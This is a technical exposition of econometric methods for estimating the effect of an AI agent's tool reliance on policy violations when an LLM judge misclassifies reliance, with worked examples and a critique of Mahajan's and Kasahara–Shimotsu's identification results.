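The line adds equal numbers of easy and hard tasks to the relying runs, which lowers the share of hard tasks among them from 83% to 64%. It also removes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks from the non-relying runs, which were already mostly easy, so those become easier as well. If ε averaged +0.08 in relying runs and −0.08 in non-relying runs in both arms, its overall average would be −0.032 without the line and +0.032 with it, a difference ruled out by assigning the line with a coin toss.

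In the job-training experiment, Mahajan's assumption would mean that workers who turn down an offer of training are on average as motivated as workers who had no offer and found no training elsewhere. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno point out that the assumption allows endogeneity but rules out selection. People who refuse an offer probably differ from people who never received one, and the more the offer changes who gets trained, the less plausible the assumption becomes.

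Like DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, Kasahara and Shimotsu trace the problem to Mahajan's use of a single binary instrument for both misclassification and endogeneity. An evaluator with a second suitable variable, such as a covariate or another judge's flags, could use it to find the error rates and keep the prompt line for the Wald estimate. *Identifying the effect of a mis-classified, binary, endogenous regressor* (DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, 2019), the journal version of the work, repeats the disproof, and later papers such as *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) accept it.

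### What the calculation gives anyway

Nothing stops an evaluator from running the Mahajan–Hu calculation on an endogenous behaviour. With hidden difficulty back in the example and a judge with a0 = 0.10 and a1 = 0.20 in both arms, the data are:

| Arm | Flagged? | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | No | 690 | 191 |
| Without the line | Yes | 310 | 169 |
| With the line | No | 410 | 123 |
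| With the line | Yes | 590 | 317 |

The eigenvalues of G F⁻¹ now solve λ² − 0.80 λ + 0.142 = 0, so they are 0.266 and 0.534. The estimated effect is their difference, 0.268, but the true effect is 0.20. The eigenvectors give a miss rate of 8% and a false-positive rate of −2%.

An error rate cannot be negative, so the negative estimate here is a sign that one of Mahajan's premises may be false. But the evaluator could easily dismiss it as chance, because about one experiment in nine of this size gives a negative estimate even when all the premises hold.

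Whether the warning appears depends on the judge. A judge with constant error rates changes only the eigenvectors, so the estimated effect is 0.268 whichever such judge the evaluator uses. With a perfect judge, both estimated error rates are −17%, which is obviously impossible. With an imperfect one, each estimate is below the true rate by 0.17 × (1 − a0 − a1), a gap that shrinks as the judge gets worse. If the judge's false-positive rate were 15% instead of 10%, the estimated error rates would be 4% and 9%. These are plausible rates for a good judge, but the estimated effect would be just as wrong as before.

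If the confounding ran in the other direction, no judge would trigger a warning. Suppose hard tasks lead to fewer violations, so that the chance of one is 0.50 + 0.20 T* − 0.40 U. The calculation would then estimate error rates of 28% in both directions for a perfect judge, and an effect of 0.09. In both versions of the example, the mix of tasks among the relying runs differs between the arms, and the calculation uses the resulting difference in violation rates to estimate the judge's error rates.

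### More versions of the prompt do not help

Lewbel's method needs three arms where Mahajan's needs two, and counting equations suggests that adding still more arms could solve the problem. Each arm gives two average outcomes, one for flagged runs and one for unflagged runs. The unknowns are β, c, a0 and a1, plus the average of ε among the relying runs in each arm. (The average among the other runs follows from it, because ε averages zero across each arm.) With K arms there are 2K equations and K + 4 unknowns, so with four arms there are eight of each.

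DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno prove that average outcomes do not identify the effect, however many arms there are. Their proof is algebraic, but a graph conveys the reason. Write W for the Wald estimate, β / (1 − a0 − a1). The average outcome of all runs in an arm is then

c − a0 W + W × flag rate.

If we plot each arm's average outcome against its flag rate, all the arms lie on one straight line. Two arms are enough to find its slope and height, and further arms only confirm them. These two numbers depend on four unknowns, β, c, a0 and a1. Each arm also gives an equation for its flagged runs alone, but that equation adds a new unknown, the average of ε among that arm's relying runs, which can take whatever value makes the equation hold.

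In the running example, many combinations of error rates and effects produce the counts in the last table. Here are three. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the arm without the line, except in the cells for error rates.

| a0, a1 | Reliance rate | Violation rate, relying runs | Violation rate, other runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 (true values) | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.633, 0.557 | 0.243, 0.167 | 0.20 |
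| 0, 0 | 0.31, 0.59 | 0.545, 0.537 | 0.277, 0.300 | 0.286 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.71 | 0.882, 0.587 | 0.230, 0.081 | 0.157 |

In every row, the line is a valid instrument, the error rates are the same in both arms, the error is non-differential, and reliance adds the same amount on every task. The rows differ in how accurate the judge is and in how strongly hidden difficulty influences both reliance and violations. No number of runs would be enough to tell the rows apart.

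Any such experiment has a counterpart to the second row. If the judge is perfect, the flagged runs are the relying runs, and hidden factors could explain any difference in their violation rates between the arms. Average outcomes can therefore never show that the judge makes mistakes when the behaviour may be endogenous.

The theorem concerns averages. For many outcomes, such as the cost of a run, the data also include the spread and shape of the distribution. For a yes/no outcome such as a violation, the rate in each cell of the table determines the whole distribution, so its spread and shape add no information.

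### A repair that uses squares and cubes

DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno's solution for outcomes with more than two values makes stronger assumptions about ε, the unexplained part of the outcome. A valid instrument only has to leave the average of ε the same in both arms. Their solution also requires the averages of ε² and ε³ to be the same, so that the line does not change the spread or skewness of ε. It also extends non-differential error to ε², which means that the flag must not help predict the spread of ε once the true behaviour and the arm are known.

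The squares are useful because they add an equation without adding an unknown. The difference in the average of Y² between the arms depends on the confounding, specifically on how much the line changes the average of T*ε. The difference in the average of YT, the outcome counted only in flagged runs, depends on the same quantity. Combining the two equations eliminates that quantity and leaves an equation about the judge.

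Let Δ stand for the average with the line minus the average without it. The 2017 version of the work, *Mis-classified, Binary, Endogenous Regressors*, uses covariances with the instrument, which for two arms amounts to the same thing:

ΔY = θ1 ΔT

Δ(Y²) = 2 θ1 Δ(YT) − θ2 ΔT

Δ(Y³) = 3 θ1 Δ(Y²T) − 3 θ2 Δ(YT) + θ3 ΔT.

The evaluator can observe everything here except the three θs, and can solve for them one at a time. They are related to the effect and the error rates as follows:

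θ1 = β / (1 − a0 − a1)

θ2 = θ1² (1 + a0 − a1)

θ3 = θ1³ [(1 − a0 − a1)² + 6 a0 (1 − a1)].

The first is the Wald estimate. The effect has the same sign as θ1, and its square is

β² = 3 (θ2/θ1)² − 2 (θ3/θ1).

To see this work, suppose that a program gives each run a severity score of 0.10 + 0.20 T* + 0.40 U. (We could add random noise unrelated to everything else, and it would cancel out of the answer.) With the usual judge, the differences between the arms are:

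| ΔT | ΔY | Δ(Y²) | Δ(YT) | Δ(Y³) | Δ(Y²T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.148 | 0.0488 | 0.0876 |

These give θ1 = 0.2857, θ2 = 0.0735 and θ3 = 0.0226. The formula for β² gives 0.04, so the effect is 0.20, which is the true value. Dividing 0.20 by 0.2857 gives 1 − a0 − a1 = 0.70, so the two error rates sum to 0.30. Since θ2/θ1² is 0.90, a1 exceeds a0 by 0.10. Therefore a0 is 0.10 and a1 is 0.20.

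The second equation is useful even without the third, because it gives a1 − a0. If this difference is not zero, the judge must be making mistakes, although the difference would also be zero for a judge that errs equally often in both directions. The second equation also identifies the effect if one of the error rates is known. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno give the example of a study of smoking in pregnancy, where a woman who did not smoke seems unlikely to say that she had. If a0 = 0, then a1 − a0 is the false-negative rate.

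### Why this fails for a yes/no outcome

The repair can't help with policy violations. In the running example, c is 0.30 and β is 0.20. In a run without reliance, ε = Y − 0.30, which is 0.70 if there is a violation and −0.30 if there is none. In a run with reliance, ε = Y − 0.50, which is 0.50 or −0.50. The values 0.50 and −0.50 therefore occur only when the agent relied on the tool, which happens in 30% of runs without the line and 70% of runs with it, so ε cannot have the same distribution in both arms.

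The same is true of every nonzero effect strictly between −1 and 1. The two values ε can take in relying runs then differ from the two it can take in other runs, so any first stage changes how often each value occurs. The coin toss makes difficulty independent of the line, but it doesn't prevent this, because for a yes/no outcome ε depends on reliance as well as on difficulty and luck.

The average of ε² is 0.206 without the line and 0.222 with it. This looks like a minor violation of the assumption, but the result is far off. Since Y² = Y when Y is 0 or 1, Δ(Y²) is 0.08 instead of 0.064, and the second equation gives

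θ2 = (2 × 0.2857 × 0.148 − 0.08) / 0.28 = 0.0163.

Dividing by θ1² gives 1 + a0 − a1 = 0.20, so a1 − a0 = 0.80. The true difference is 0.10. An evaluator who assumed the judge never raises false flags would conclude that it misses 80% of relying runs and estimate the effect at 0.286 × 0.20 = 0.057.

If the evaluator also uses the third equation, the formula for β² gives exactly 1. This happens for any data with a yes/no outcome and a nonzero Wald estimate, because substituting Y for Y² and Y³ makes everything else cancel. The assumptions allow no nonzero effect other than 1 or −1 for such an outcome. In this example, the corresponding error rates are −1.65 and −0.85, which are impossible because an error rate cannot be negative.

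A finely graded score can meet the assumptions only if reliance adds the same amount to it in every run. Any variation in the effect becomes part of ε, which then varies with reliance across arms. Suppose reliance adds 0.15 to the severity score on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones. The average effect is still 0.20, but the formula gives 0.279, hardly better than the uncorrected Wald estimate of 0.286, and an impossible false-positive rate of −24%.

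This excludes many scores an evaluator might want to use. The effect on a severity score is not a constant shift if most runs score zero and reliance gives only a few of them a high score. The number of violations in a run has a similar problem, because the spread of a count usually grows with its average. The cost or length of a run is a better candidate if few runs are close to a floor or a limit.

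DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno consider their assumptions fairly natural for someone who already accepts the usual ones, and observe that a researcher who reports results for both an outcome and its logarithm has implicitly assumed full independence. This is a fair point about common practice, but it does not make the assumptions true. If reliance adds ten cents to the cost of every run, it adds a different percentage to runs with different costs, so the evaluator must know which scale is right. With two arms, the three equations are just enough to determine the three unknowns, so none is left to check that choice.

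### Limits on the effect

With a yes/no outcome and one instrument, the evaluator can only find a range for the effect. The flag rates limit 1 − a0 − a1, which puts the effect between 0.08 and 0.286, as before. Frazis and Loewenstein (2002), in *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*, combined the instrumental-variable estimate with limits on the error rates in this way. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno prove that these limits are sharp, meaning that the data are compatible with every effect between them, if the evaluator does not assume non-differential error.

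Knowing something about the judge's errors narrows the range. With flag rates of 0.31 and 0.59, the lower limit rises from 0.08 to 0.169 if the evaluator knows that the judge never raises false flags, to 0.197 if the evaluator knows that the judge never misses reliance, and to 0.109 if the evaluator knows only that the two error rates are equal.

Assuming non-differential error also raises the lower limit, because some pairs of error rates would then imply impossible violation rates. In an arm of 1,000 runs, the violation rate among relying runs is

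(flagged violations − a0 × all violations) / (flagged runs − a0 × 1,000).

The subtraction works because a judge that flagged a share a0 of all runs, regardless of reliance, would flag the same share of the violations. Without the line, there are 310 flagged runs and 360 violations, 169 of which are flagged. If a0 were 0.25, the violation rate among relying runs would be (169 − 90) / (310 − 250) = 1.32, which is impossible. The largest a0 that keeps the rate at or below 1 is 0.22.

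The unflagged runs in the arm with the line put an upper limit on a1 in the same way. If a1 were 0.30, the number of violations among the runs without reliance in that arm would be negative. The largest possible value of a1 is 0.28, so 1 − a0 − a1 is at least 0.50 and the effect is at least 0.143. The range is now 0.143 to 0.286, a little under three quarters as wide as before.

For a continuous outcome, DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno apply the same idea to averages. Each candidate pair of error rates implies a share of flagged runs that are relying runs and an average outcome for those relying runs. If the share is 60%, the average can't be higher than that of the 60% of flagged runs with the highest outcomes, or lower than that of the 60% with the lowest. Any pair that implies an average outside this range is impossible.

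Additional versions of the prompt can raise the lower limit on the effect, although they never identify it. Suppose the evaluator adds one version that discourages tool use, under which the agent relies on the tool in 10% of runs, and another that very insistently encourages it, under which the agent does so in 90%. The flag rates would be 0.17 and 0.73. Then a0 can be at most 0.17 and a1 at most 0.27, so the effect is at least 0.16, without assuming non-differential error. The lower limit approaches the true effect as the most extreme prompts approach no reliance and constant reliance.

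None of this lowers the upper limit, which is the effect if the judge is perfect, because average outcomes are always compatible with a perfect judge. Lowering it requires evidence that the judge makes mistakes, and for a yes/no outcome that evidence has to come from outside the experiment.

### What holds for any judge

The upper limit depends on the judge's error rates being the same in both arms, or at least on the prompt line not affecting the flag directly. The judge that treats the line as evidence of reliance gives a Wald estimate of 0.154, which would exclude the true effect of 0.20 if used as an upper limit.

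*Heterogeneous treatment effects with mismeasured endogenous treatment* (Ura, 2018) covers a case in between, where the errors can depend on the same hidden factors as the outcome. It obtains finite limits on the effect even then, and the Wald estimate remains an upper limit. The line must still affect the flag only by changing the behaviour. For example, the judge described earlier misses reliance in 10% of relying runs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, whatever the prompt. It flags 220 runs without the line and 540 with it, and the Wald estimate is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, which is above the true effect.

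The lower limit of 0.08 holds for any judge, because it doesn't use the flags. The outcome difference equals the effect multiplied by the first stage, and a first stage cannot be larger than 1. So if the line is a valid instrument and raises reliance, the effect must be at least as large as the outcome difference. If the evaluator does not know whether the line raises or lowers reliance, the effect must still be at least that large in size, but it could have either sign.

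Ura (2016) has a similar result for quantiles, such as the median cost of a run. The difference between the arms at a given quantile is a lower limit on the effect at that quantile, even if nobody has measured the behaviour. This requires that the line never makes reliance less likely, whatever the hidden circumstances of a run.

A lower limit on the effect can be enough for a decision. Suppose the operator would restrict the search tool if reliance on it raised the violation rate by more than 5 percentage points. With 5,000 runs in each arm, the 95% interval for the outcome difference would be about 6 to 10 points, so the operator could restrict the tool without using a judge. But if the outcome difference were 3 points, the true effect could still be well above 5 points, and the operator would need to know more about the first stage.

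### Sampling error and small effects

With 1,000 runs per arm, sampling error widens all these ranges. The 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.12 for the outcome difference and about 0.14 to 0.43 for the Wald estimate, so the range for the effect widens from 0.08 to 0.286 to roughly 0.04 to 0.43.

The repair for graded outcomes needs even more data and, like Mahajan's method, is weakly identified when the effect is small. In *Mis-classified, Binary, Endogenous Regressors*, DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno simulated experiments with 1,000 observations, in which the instrument raised the true behaviour from 15% to 85% and all the assumptions held. With error rates of 10% in each direction and an effect of half a standard deviation of ε, the usual method could not produce a confidence interval in 32% of the simulations, for instance because the formula required the square root of a negative number. The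 95% intervals it did produce contained the true effect only 59% of the time. With an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, the intervals were reliable. In the running example, the effect of twenty percentage points is only about 0.43 standard deviations and the first stage is smaller, at 0.40, so even this effect counts as small.

Their alternative tests each pair of error rates in a grid against the three equations and the limits described above, and keeps the pairs that the data do not reject. It then multiplies the smallest and largest values of 1 − a0 − a1 among these pairs by the ends of an interval for the Wald estimate. In the same simulations, nearly all the resulting intervals contained the true effect, and their median width was 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 1.85 for the usual method.

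The cautious interval is too wide when the effect is large and the measurement is poor. With error rates of 30% in each direction and an effect of three standard deviations, its median width was 6.85, compared with 1.55 for the usual interval, which works well in that case. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno therefore suggest reporting the usual interval if it exists and lies inside the cautious one, and reporting the cautious one otherwise. Across their simulations, intervals chosen this way covered the true effect at least 92% of the time.

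For a yes/no outcome, the evaluator can use the same procedure without the equations that involve squares and cubes, which gives an interval based on the limits alone. Testing whether there is any effect doesn't require this procedure. When the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the Wald estimate is zero exactly when the effect is zero, so an ordinary test of the estimate is valid as long as the line strongly influences the flags. Testing the difference in outcomes between the arms is simpler, and it remains valid even when the line changes the judge's error rates.

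## When judge errors depend on the instrument: the covariate and constant-sum corrections

Mahajan's theorem and the repairs by DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno require the judge's error rates to be the same with and without the prompt line. Kasahara and Shimotsu (*Econometric Theory*, 2022) aim to remove this condition. They use the instrument Z to correct for confounding and allow it to change the judge's error rates. To correct for misclassification, they use an observed covariate V, which may affect the outcome directly but must not affect the judge's error rates.

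Suppose that V is the type of request, delivery or billing. The model is

Y = α(V) + β(V) T* + ε, with E[ε | Z, V] = 0.

The baseline violation rate α and the effect β can differ between the two types. The unmeasured causes in ε must average zero in each of the four combinations of arm and type. Assigning the arm by coin toss within each type ensures this.

### The assumptions in plain words

| Assumption | Meaning in the example |
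|---|---|
| 1(a) | For runs of the same type, arm and true behaviour, the flag gives no further information about violations (non-differential error). |
| 1(b) | For runs of the same type and true behaviour, the unmeasured causes of violations have the same average in both arms. |
| 1(c) | The line changes how often the agent relies on the tool, for both types. |
| 1(d) | Within an arm, the judge has the same a0 and the same a1 for both types. |
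| 1(e) | Within each arm, the agent relies on the tool more often for one type than for the other. |
| 1(f) | In each arm, the judge flags relying runs more often than other runs, and makes some errors of both kinds. |
| 1(g) | For each type, relying and non-relying runs have different violation rates. |
| 1(h) | Every cell contains both relying and non-relying runs. |
| 2 | The line multiplies the odds of reliance by a different factor for each type. |

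The odds are the chance of reliance divided by the chance of no reliance. Kasahara and Shimotsu write Assumption 2 as an inequality between two ratios of probabilities, which rearranges to the version in the table. The assumption is easy to violate. In the running example, the line raises reliance from 0.1 to 0.5 on easy tasks and from 0.5 to 0.9 on hard ones. The odds rise ninefold in both cases, from 1/9 to 1 and from 1 to 9, so difficulty could not serve as V even if the evaluator had a record of it.

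### Twelve equations in twelve unknowns

Take the exogenous version of the example and the judge that flags more readily when the line is present, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 without the line and 0.30 and 0.05 with it. Let the line raise reliance from 20% to 80% on delivery requests and from 40% to 60% on billing requests. Delivery requests have violation rates of 0.20 without reliance and 0.40 with it, and billing requests 0.40 and 0.60. With 1,000 runs in each cell, the evaluator sees these counts:

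| Arm | Type | Flagged runs | Violations | Violations in flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | Delivery | 240 | 240 | 80 |
| Without the line | Billing | 380 | 480 | 216 |
| With the line | Delivery | 820 | 360 | 316 |
| With the line | Billing | 690 | 520 | 390 |

Each cell supplies three numbers, so there are twelve equations. There are also twelve unknowns: the four reliance rates, two error rates in each arm, and two violation rates for each type.

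The solution extends Hu's matrix argument. For each cell, let Q(Z,V) be a table with 1 and the violation rate in its top row, and in its bottom row the flag rate and the share of runs with both a flag and a violation. Under 1(a), 1(b) and 1(d),

Q(Z,V) = L(Z) Λ(Z,V) M(V)ᵀ.

L(Z) contains the judge's flag rates for non-relying and relying runs, M(V) contains the violation rates for the same two kinds of run, and each has a top row of ones. Λ(Z,V) has the shares of non-relying and relying runs on its diagonal. The judge's table depends only on the arm and the violation table only on the type, so a chain of all four cells removes everything but one of them:

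Q(0,0) Q(1,0)⁻¹ Q(1,1) Q(0,1)⁻¹ = L(0) D L(0)⁻¹,

where D is diagonal. The first two cells are both delivery requests, so their violation table cancels. The middle two are both from the arm with the line, which cancels that arm's judge table, and the last two are both billing requests.

In the example, the product has rows (2.994, −3.274) and (0.262, 0.048), and its eigenvalues are 2.667 and 0.375. The eigenvectors, scaled so that the top entry is 1, are (1, 0.10) and (1, 0.80). Their second entries are the judge's flag rates without the line, 10% for non-relying runs and 80% for relying ones. Swapping the arms in the chain gives the rates with the line, 30% and 95%. The evaluator can then calculate the true reliance rates and a Wald estimate for each type, which is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20 for delivery and 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 for billing. The Wald estimate from the raw flags is 0.18.

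If the line multiplied the odds by the same factor for both types, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and we could learn nothing about the judge from the product. Here the factors are 16 and 2.25. Even though they are far apart, the standard error of the effect is about 0.035 for delivery and 0.06 for billing. Both standard errors would grow without limit as the factors approached each other.

### Which variable could serve as the covariate

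Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest choosing V from studies that compare survey answers with official records. One such study, of food stamps in Illinois and Maryland, found no statistical association between misreporting and gender after controlling for other characteristics. Another, using Danish registers, found that neither gender nor age was related to errors in reported schooling. The equivalent for a judge is a set of human-labelled runs that is large enough to reveal a difference in a0 or a1 between values of V, but shows none.

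The task's domain is the obvious candidate, because evaluators already record it and it probably affects reliance. It may also affect violations directly, which the method allows. But the share of compliant answers that FAR.AI's three-grader judge missed was about three times as large on biology as on cyberattacks. If the miss rate of a judge of reliance varies as much between domains, domain fails 1(d).

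A randomised setting that the judge cannot see is more likely to work. The evaluator might slow down the search tool in half of the runs, so that the agent uses it less, and remove all timing information from the transcript. This keeps the setting itself from influencing the verdict, but it doesn't guarantee 1(d), because the setting can still change which tasks the agent relies on the tool for. For the judge that misses more reliance on hard tasks, the miss rate without the line was 0.27. If a slow tool led the agent to rely on it only for hard tasks, the miss rate would rise to 0.30. The setting would also have to change the factor by which the line multiplies the odds, and there is no general reason why it should.

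Sampling temperature, which controls how random the agent's word choice is, looks worse on every count. It changes the text the judge reads, so removing the temperature from the log would not hide it. It also has no obvious effect on reliance, and 1(e) requires such an effect in both arms.

Non-differential error (1(a)) can fail on its own, whatever the covariate. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote ones, and among comparable postings, the remote jobs it missed paid 8 log points (about 8%) more than those it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the resulting bias in the estimated pay gap came from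 which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

Long agent transcripts could cause the same problem, since they make reliance easier to overlook and give the agent more opportunities to break a rule. Kasahara and Shimotsu note that controlling for many observed characteristics may reduce such problems in surveys. But transcript length is an awkward control, because relying on the tool may make a transcript longer.

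### Testing the premises together

Kasahara and Shimotsu present their result as a solution for an endogenous behaviour, but the contradiction in Mahajan's extension is still present within each value of V. They and *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* suggest that the extension failed only because it used one instrument for two problems, in which case a second variable should be enough.

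Fix the type of request. Let m0 and m1 be the averages of ε among non-relying and relying runs of that type. By 1(b), these averages are the same in both arms. Let p0 and p1 be the reliance rates for that type without and with the line. The model requires ε to average zero in each cell, so

m0 + (m1 − m0) p0 = 0

m0 + (m1 − m0) p1 = 0.

As in the disproof of Mahajan's extension, subtracting one line from the other shows that either p1 = p0 or m1 = m0. Assumption 1(c) rules out p1 = p0, so m1 = m0, and both must be zero. The behaviour is therefore exogenous given V.

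The paper's own equations lead to the same conclusion. One of them gives the gap in average outcome between runs with and without the behaviour as β(V) + m1 − m0. In the system of twelve equations, a cell's average outcome rises by this same gap as its reliance rate goes from 0 to 1. The last step of the solution sets the gap equal to β(V), which is correct only if m1 = m0.

This derivation doesn't use the judge's flag, so the contradiction would arise even with a perfect judge, and a variable that helps only with the judge's errors cannot remove it. Kasahara and Shimotsu describe 1(b) and 1(c) as the standard instrumental-variable assumptions, but the standard condition is that ε has the same average in both arms, without first separating the runs by true behaviour. Separating them excludes selection, as it did in Mahajan's version.

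A search found no published comment, reply or corrigendum on this point. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) still cites the article as extending Mahajan's result to the endogenous case.

The error matters because the calculation can return a plausible but wrong number. We now put hidden difficulty back into the example and keep the reliance rate in every cell unchanged. On delivery requests, the line raises reliance from 0% to 60% for easy tasks and from 40% to 100% for hard ones. On billing requests, it raises reliance from 20% to 40% for easy tasks and from 60% to 80% for hard ones. Averaged over the two request types, these rates match those in the original example.

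The covariate calculation now gives an effect of 0.268 for both types, the same as the Mahajan–Hu calculation gave for the running example when the judge's error rates were constant. The covariate corrects for the judge's dependence on the line but not for the confounding. The calculation also estimates the judge's error rates as −2% and 8% without the line and 19% and −6% with it. Error rates can't be negative, so these estimates are a warning that something is wrong. But if the true error rates were 15% and 20% without the line and 30% and 15% with it, all four estimates would be positive and there would be no such warning.

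Dropping 1(b) would remove the contradiction, but each type would then have separate violation rates in each arm. That would make eight violation rates instead of four, and sixteen unknowns in twelve equations.

### What survives of the covariate correction

The method remains valid when the judge's errors depend on the arm, if the behaviour is exogenous given V and any other recorded controls. Mahajan's theorem doesn't cover that case. The evaluator must assume that the records capture everything that affects both reliance and violations, which an instrument usually makes unnecessary to assume.

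Kasahara and Shimotsu's second proposition covers a covariate that doesn't affect reliance. It requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both arms and for both types. It also keeps 1(b) and 1(c), so by the same derivation the behaviour must be exogenous given V. Mahajan's theorem then already gives the answer for each type separately, and the proof uses one type at a time.

A covariate can also help when the behaviour is endogenous, though only to limit the effect. Suppose that the effect is the same for every type of request and that the judge's error rates depend on the arm but not on the type. Let f0 and f1 be a type's flag rates without and with the line, and let r0 and r1 be the values of 1 − a0 − a1 in the two arms. In each arm, the reliance rate is the flag rate minus a0, divided by r, so for each type

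outcome difference = (β/r1) f1 − (β/r0) f0 + constant.

With three or more types whose flag rates vary enough, the evaluator can solve for β/r1 and β/r0. Neither r can exceed 1, so for a positive effect both ratios are upper limits. For this judge they are 0.308 and 0.286, so the effect is at most 0.286. The uncorrected Wald estimate of 0.18 would have been wrong as an upper limit. This argument does not use 1(a) or 1(b), because it does not split violations by whether the run was flagged.

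The fourth proposition in Kasahara and Shimotsu does allow confounding, if it runs through a hidden class with only a few values. In the running example, the class would be the task's difficulty, easy or hard. The evaluator needs a rating of difficulty, but that rating may contain errors, just as the flag is an imperfect measure of reliance. For returns to education, Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest ability as the hidden class and armed-forces test scores as its measure.

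Two difficulty levels give four kinds of run, easy or hard and with or without reliance. The method treats the rating and the flag as one combined verdict with four possible values and applies the same chain of matrices. The combined error rates may depend on the line and on difficulty, so the judge can miss reliance more often when tasks are hard. The effect can also differ between easy and hard tasks. The method estimates an effect for each class, which the evaluator can average over all runs or over those with reliance.

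The derivation above also applies within each class. The paper allows the behaviour to remain related to ε after accounting for the class, but the other assumptions rule this out, so the two classes must account for all of the confounding. If difficulty is a matter of degree, the hard tasks where the agent relies on the tool will tend to be harder than the other hard tasks, and some bias will remain.

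The correction also requires that V not affect the combined error rates, and that the line and V together shift the shares of the four kinds of run in four different ways. The paper assumes that the correct combined verdict is more likely than any single wrong one. The proof needs the judge's table to be invertible, which this assumption doesn't quite guarantee. It is enough for the combined verdict to be correct more than half the time for every kind of run.

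Finally, the outcome must have at least four possible values, because there are four kinds of run. The proof distinguishes the kinds by their outcome distributions, none of which may be a weighted sum of the others. With a yes/no outcome, each distribution is described by a single violation rate, and any rate is a weighted sum of two others. The proposition therefore cannot be used for policy violations, though it could apply to a severity score with four or more levels.

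### Why error rates vary with an instrument in practice

Steven Haider and Melvin Stephens also allow the error rates to depend on the instrument, but they need no covariate (*Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, working paper 2020, journal version 2025).

The starting example is eligibility for a programme such as Medicaid, the US health insurance for people with low incomes. A household is eligible if its income is below a threshold, and researchers have used changes in the threshold as an instrument. Survey incomes contain errors, which are most likely to misclassify households close to the threshold. When the threshold moves, the share of households near it changes, and so do the misclassification rates.

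Haider and Stephens demonstrate this with 8,031 single people whose survey answers were linked to tax records. When the threshold made 39.1% of them eligible, the false positive rate a0 was 0.068 and the miss rate a1 was 0.072. When it made 87.2% eligible, a0 was 0.149 and a1 was 0.016. As more people become eligible, a smaller share of the eligible are borderline cases, so misses become rarer. A larger share of the ineligible are borderline, so false positives become more common. Haider and Stephens found the same pattern when they compared people's reported heights with measured ones.

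Reliance on a tool may work the same way if it is a matter of degree. A line that makes reliance more common could turn borderline cases of reliance into clear ones and clear non-relying runs into borderline ones. The judge would then miss less reliance and raise more false flags, even if the line were hidden from it and the agent's style stayed the same.

### The constant-sum assumption

In the tax data, the two error rates moved in opposite directions, and their sum, a0 + a1, changed much less, from 0.140 to 0.165. Haider and Stephens therefore assume that this sum is the same for every value of the instrument. Constant error rates are a special case of this assumption.

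Some of the judges described earlier satisfy the assumption exactly:

| Judge | Sum without the line | Sum with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the line | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Goes by phrases | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Readier to flag with the line | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Misses more with the line | 0.30 | 0.65 |

If the line leads a judge to answer "yes" on ambiguous transcripts where it would otherwise answer "no", its false-positive rate rises by the share of ambiguous transcripts among non-relying runs, and its miss rate falls by their share among relying runs. The sum of the two rates stays constant only if those shares are equal. For the judge that reads the line, they are equal, because one transcript in five was ambiguous in each group. For the judge that is readier to flag, the shares are 20% among non-relying runs and 15% among relying runs, so the sum changes.

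The jailbreak evidence is mixed. FAR.AI's judge had sums of about 0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26 for Grok 4.3. The GPT judge in *MultiBreak* had sums from about 0.26 to more than 0.95, depending on which model's answers it graded.

### How the estimator works

The method needs an instrument with at least three values, such as no line, a mild line and a strong one. Let y be an arm's violation rate, c the violation rate without reliance, and s the common value of 1 − a0 − a1. For an exogenous behaviour, the covariance between flags and violations within an arm is

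Cov(T, Y) = (s/β)(y − c)(c + β − y).

This is a parabola in y, so three arms determine it. It crosses zero at c, the violation rate if the agent never relied on the tool, and at c + β, the rate if it always did. The distance between the crossings is the size of the effect, and the condition a0 + a1 < 1 determines the effect's sign. Lewbel's method also fits a parabola, but against the flag rate, which, unlike the violation rate, depends on the judge and shifts when the judge becomes more likely to flag.

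Suppose the three arms have reliance rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the judge's error rates are 0.10 and 0.20 without a line, 0.15 and 0.15 with the mild line, and 0.20 and 0.10 with the strong one. The violation rates are then 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44, and the covariances are 0.0294, 0.0350 and 0.0294. The parabola through these points is 3.5(y − 0.30)(0.50 − y), which gives the correct effect of 0.20. Lewbel's method, which assumes constant error rates, would give 0.147.

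The judge that flags more readily with the line breaks the assumption slightly, with sums of 0.30 without a line and 0.35 with the strong one. What this does to the estimate depends almost entirely on the arm in the middle:

| Sum of error rates with the mild line | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.184 |
| 0.325 | 0.200 |
| 0.35 | 0.224 |
| 0.40 | 0.342 |

The error is negligible if the sum rises steadily from arm to arm, but the estimate can be far off if the middle arm departs from that trend, because this changes the curvature of the parabola. With a sum of 0.30 in the middle arm, the corrected estimate is hardly better than the uncorrected Wald estimate of 0.18.

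In simulations with 100,000 observations, Haider and Stephens let the sum vary by about 10% across instrument values and obtained an average estimate of 1.012 for a true effect of 1. Their simulated sums varied smoothly with the rate of the true behaviour, which is the favourable case. The 2025 journal version shows that inequalities can replace the constant-sum assumption. It also reanalyses whether Medicaid eligibility displaces other health insurance and finds much less displacement after the correction.

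Like Lewbel's method, this one depends on the parabola's slight curvature and so needs a lot of data. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the estimation procedure sometimes failed to converge, and this happened at every effect size tested.

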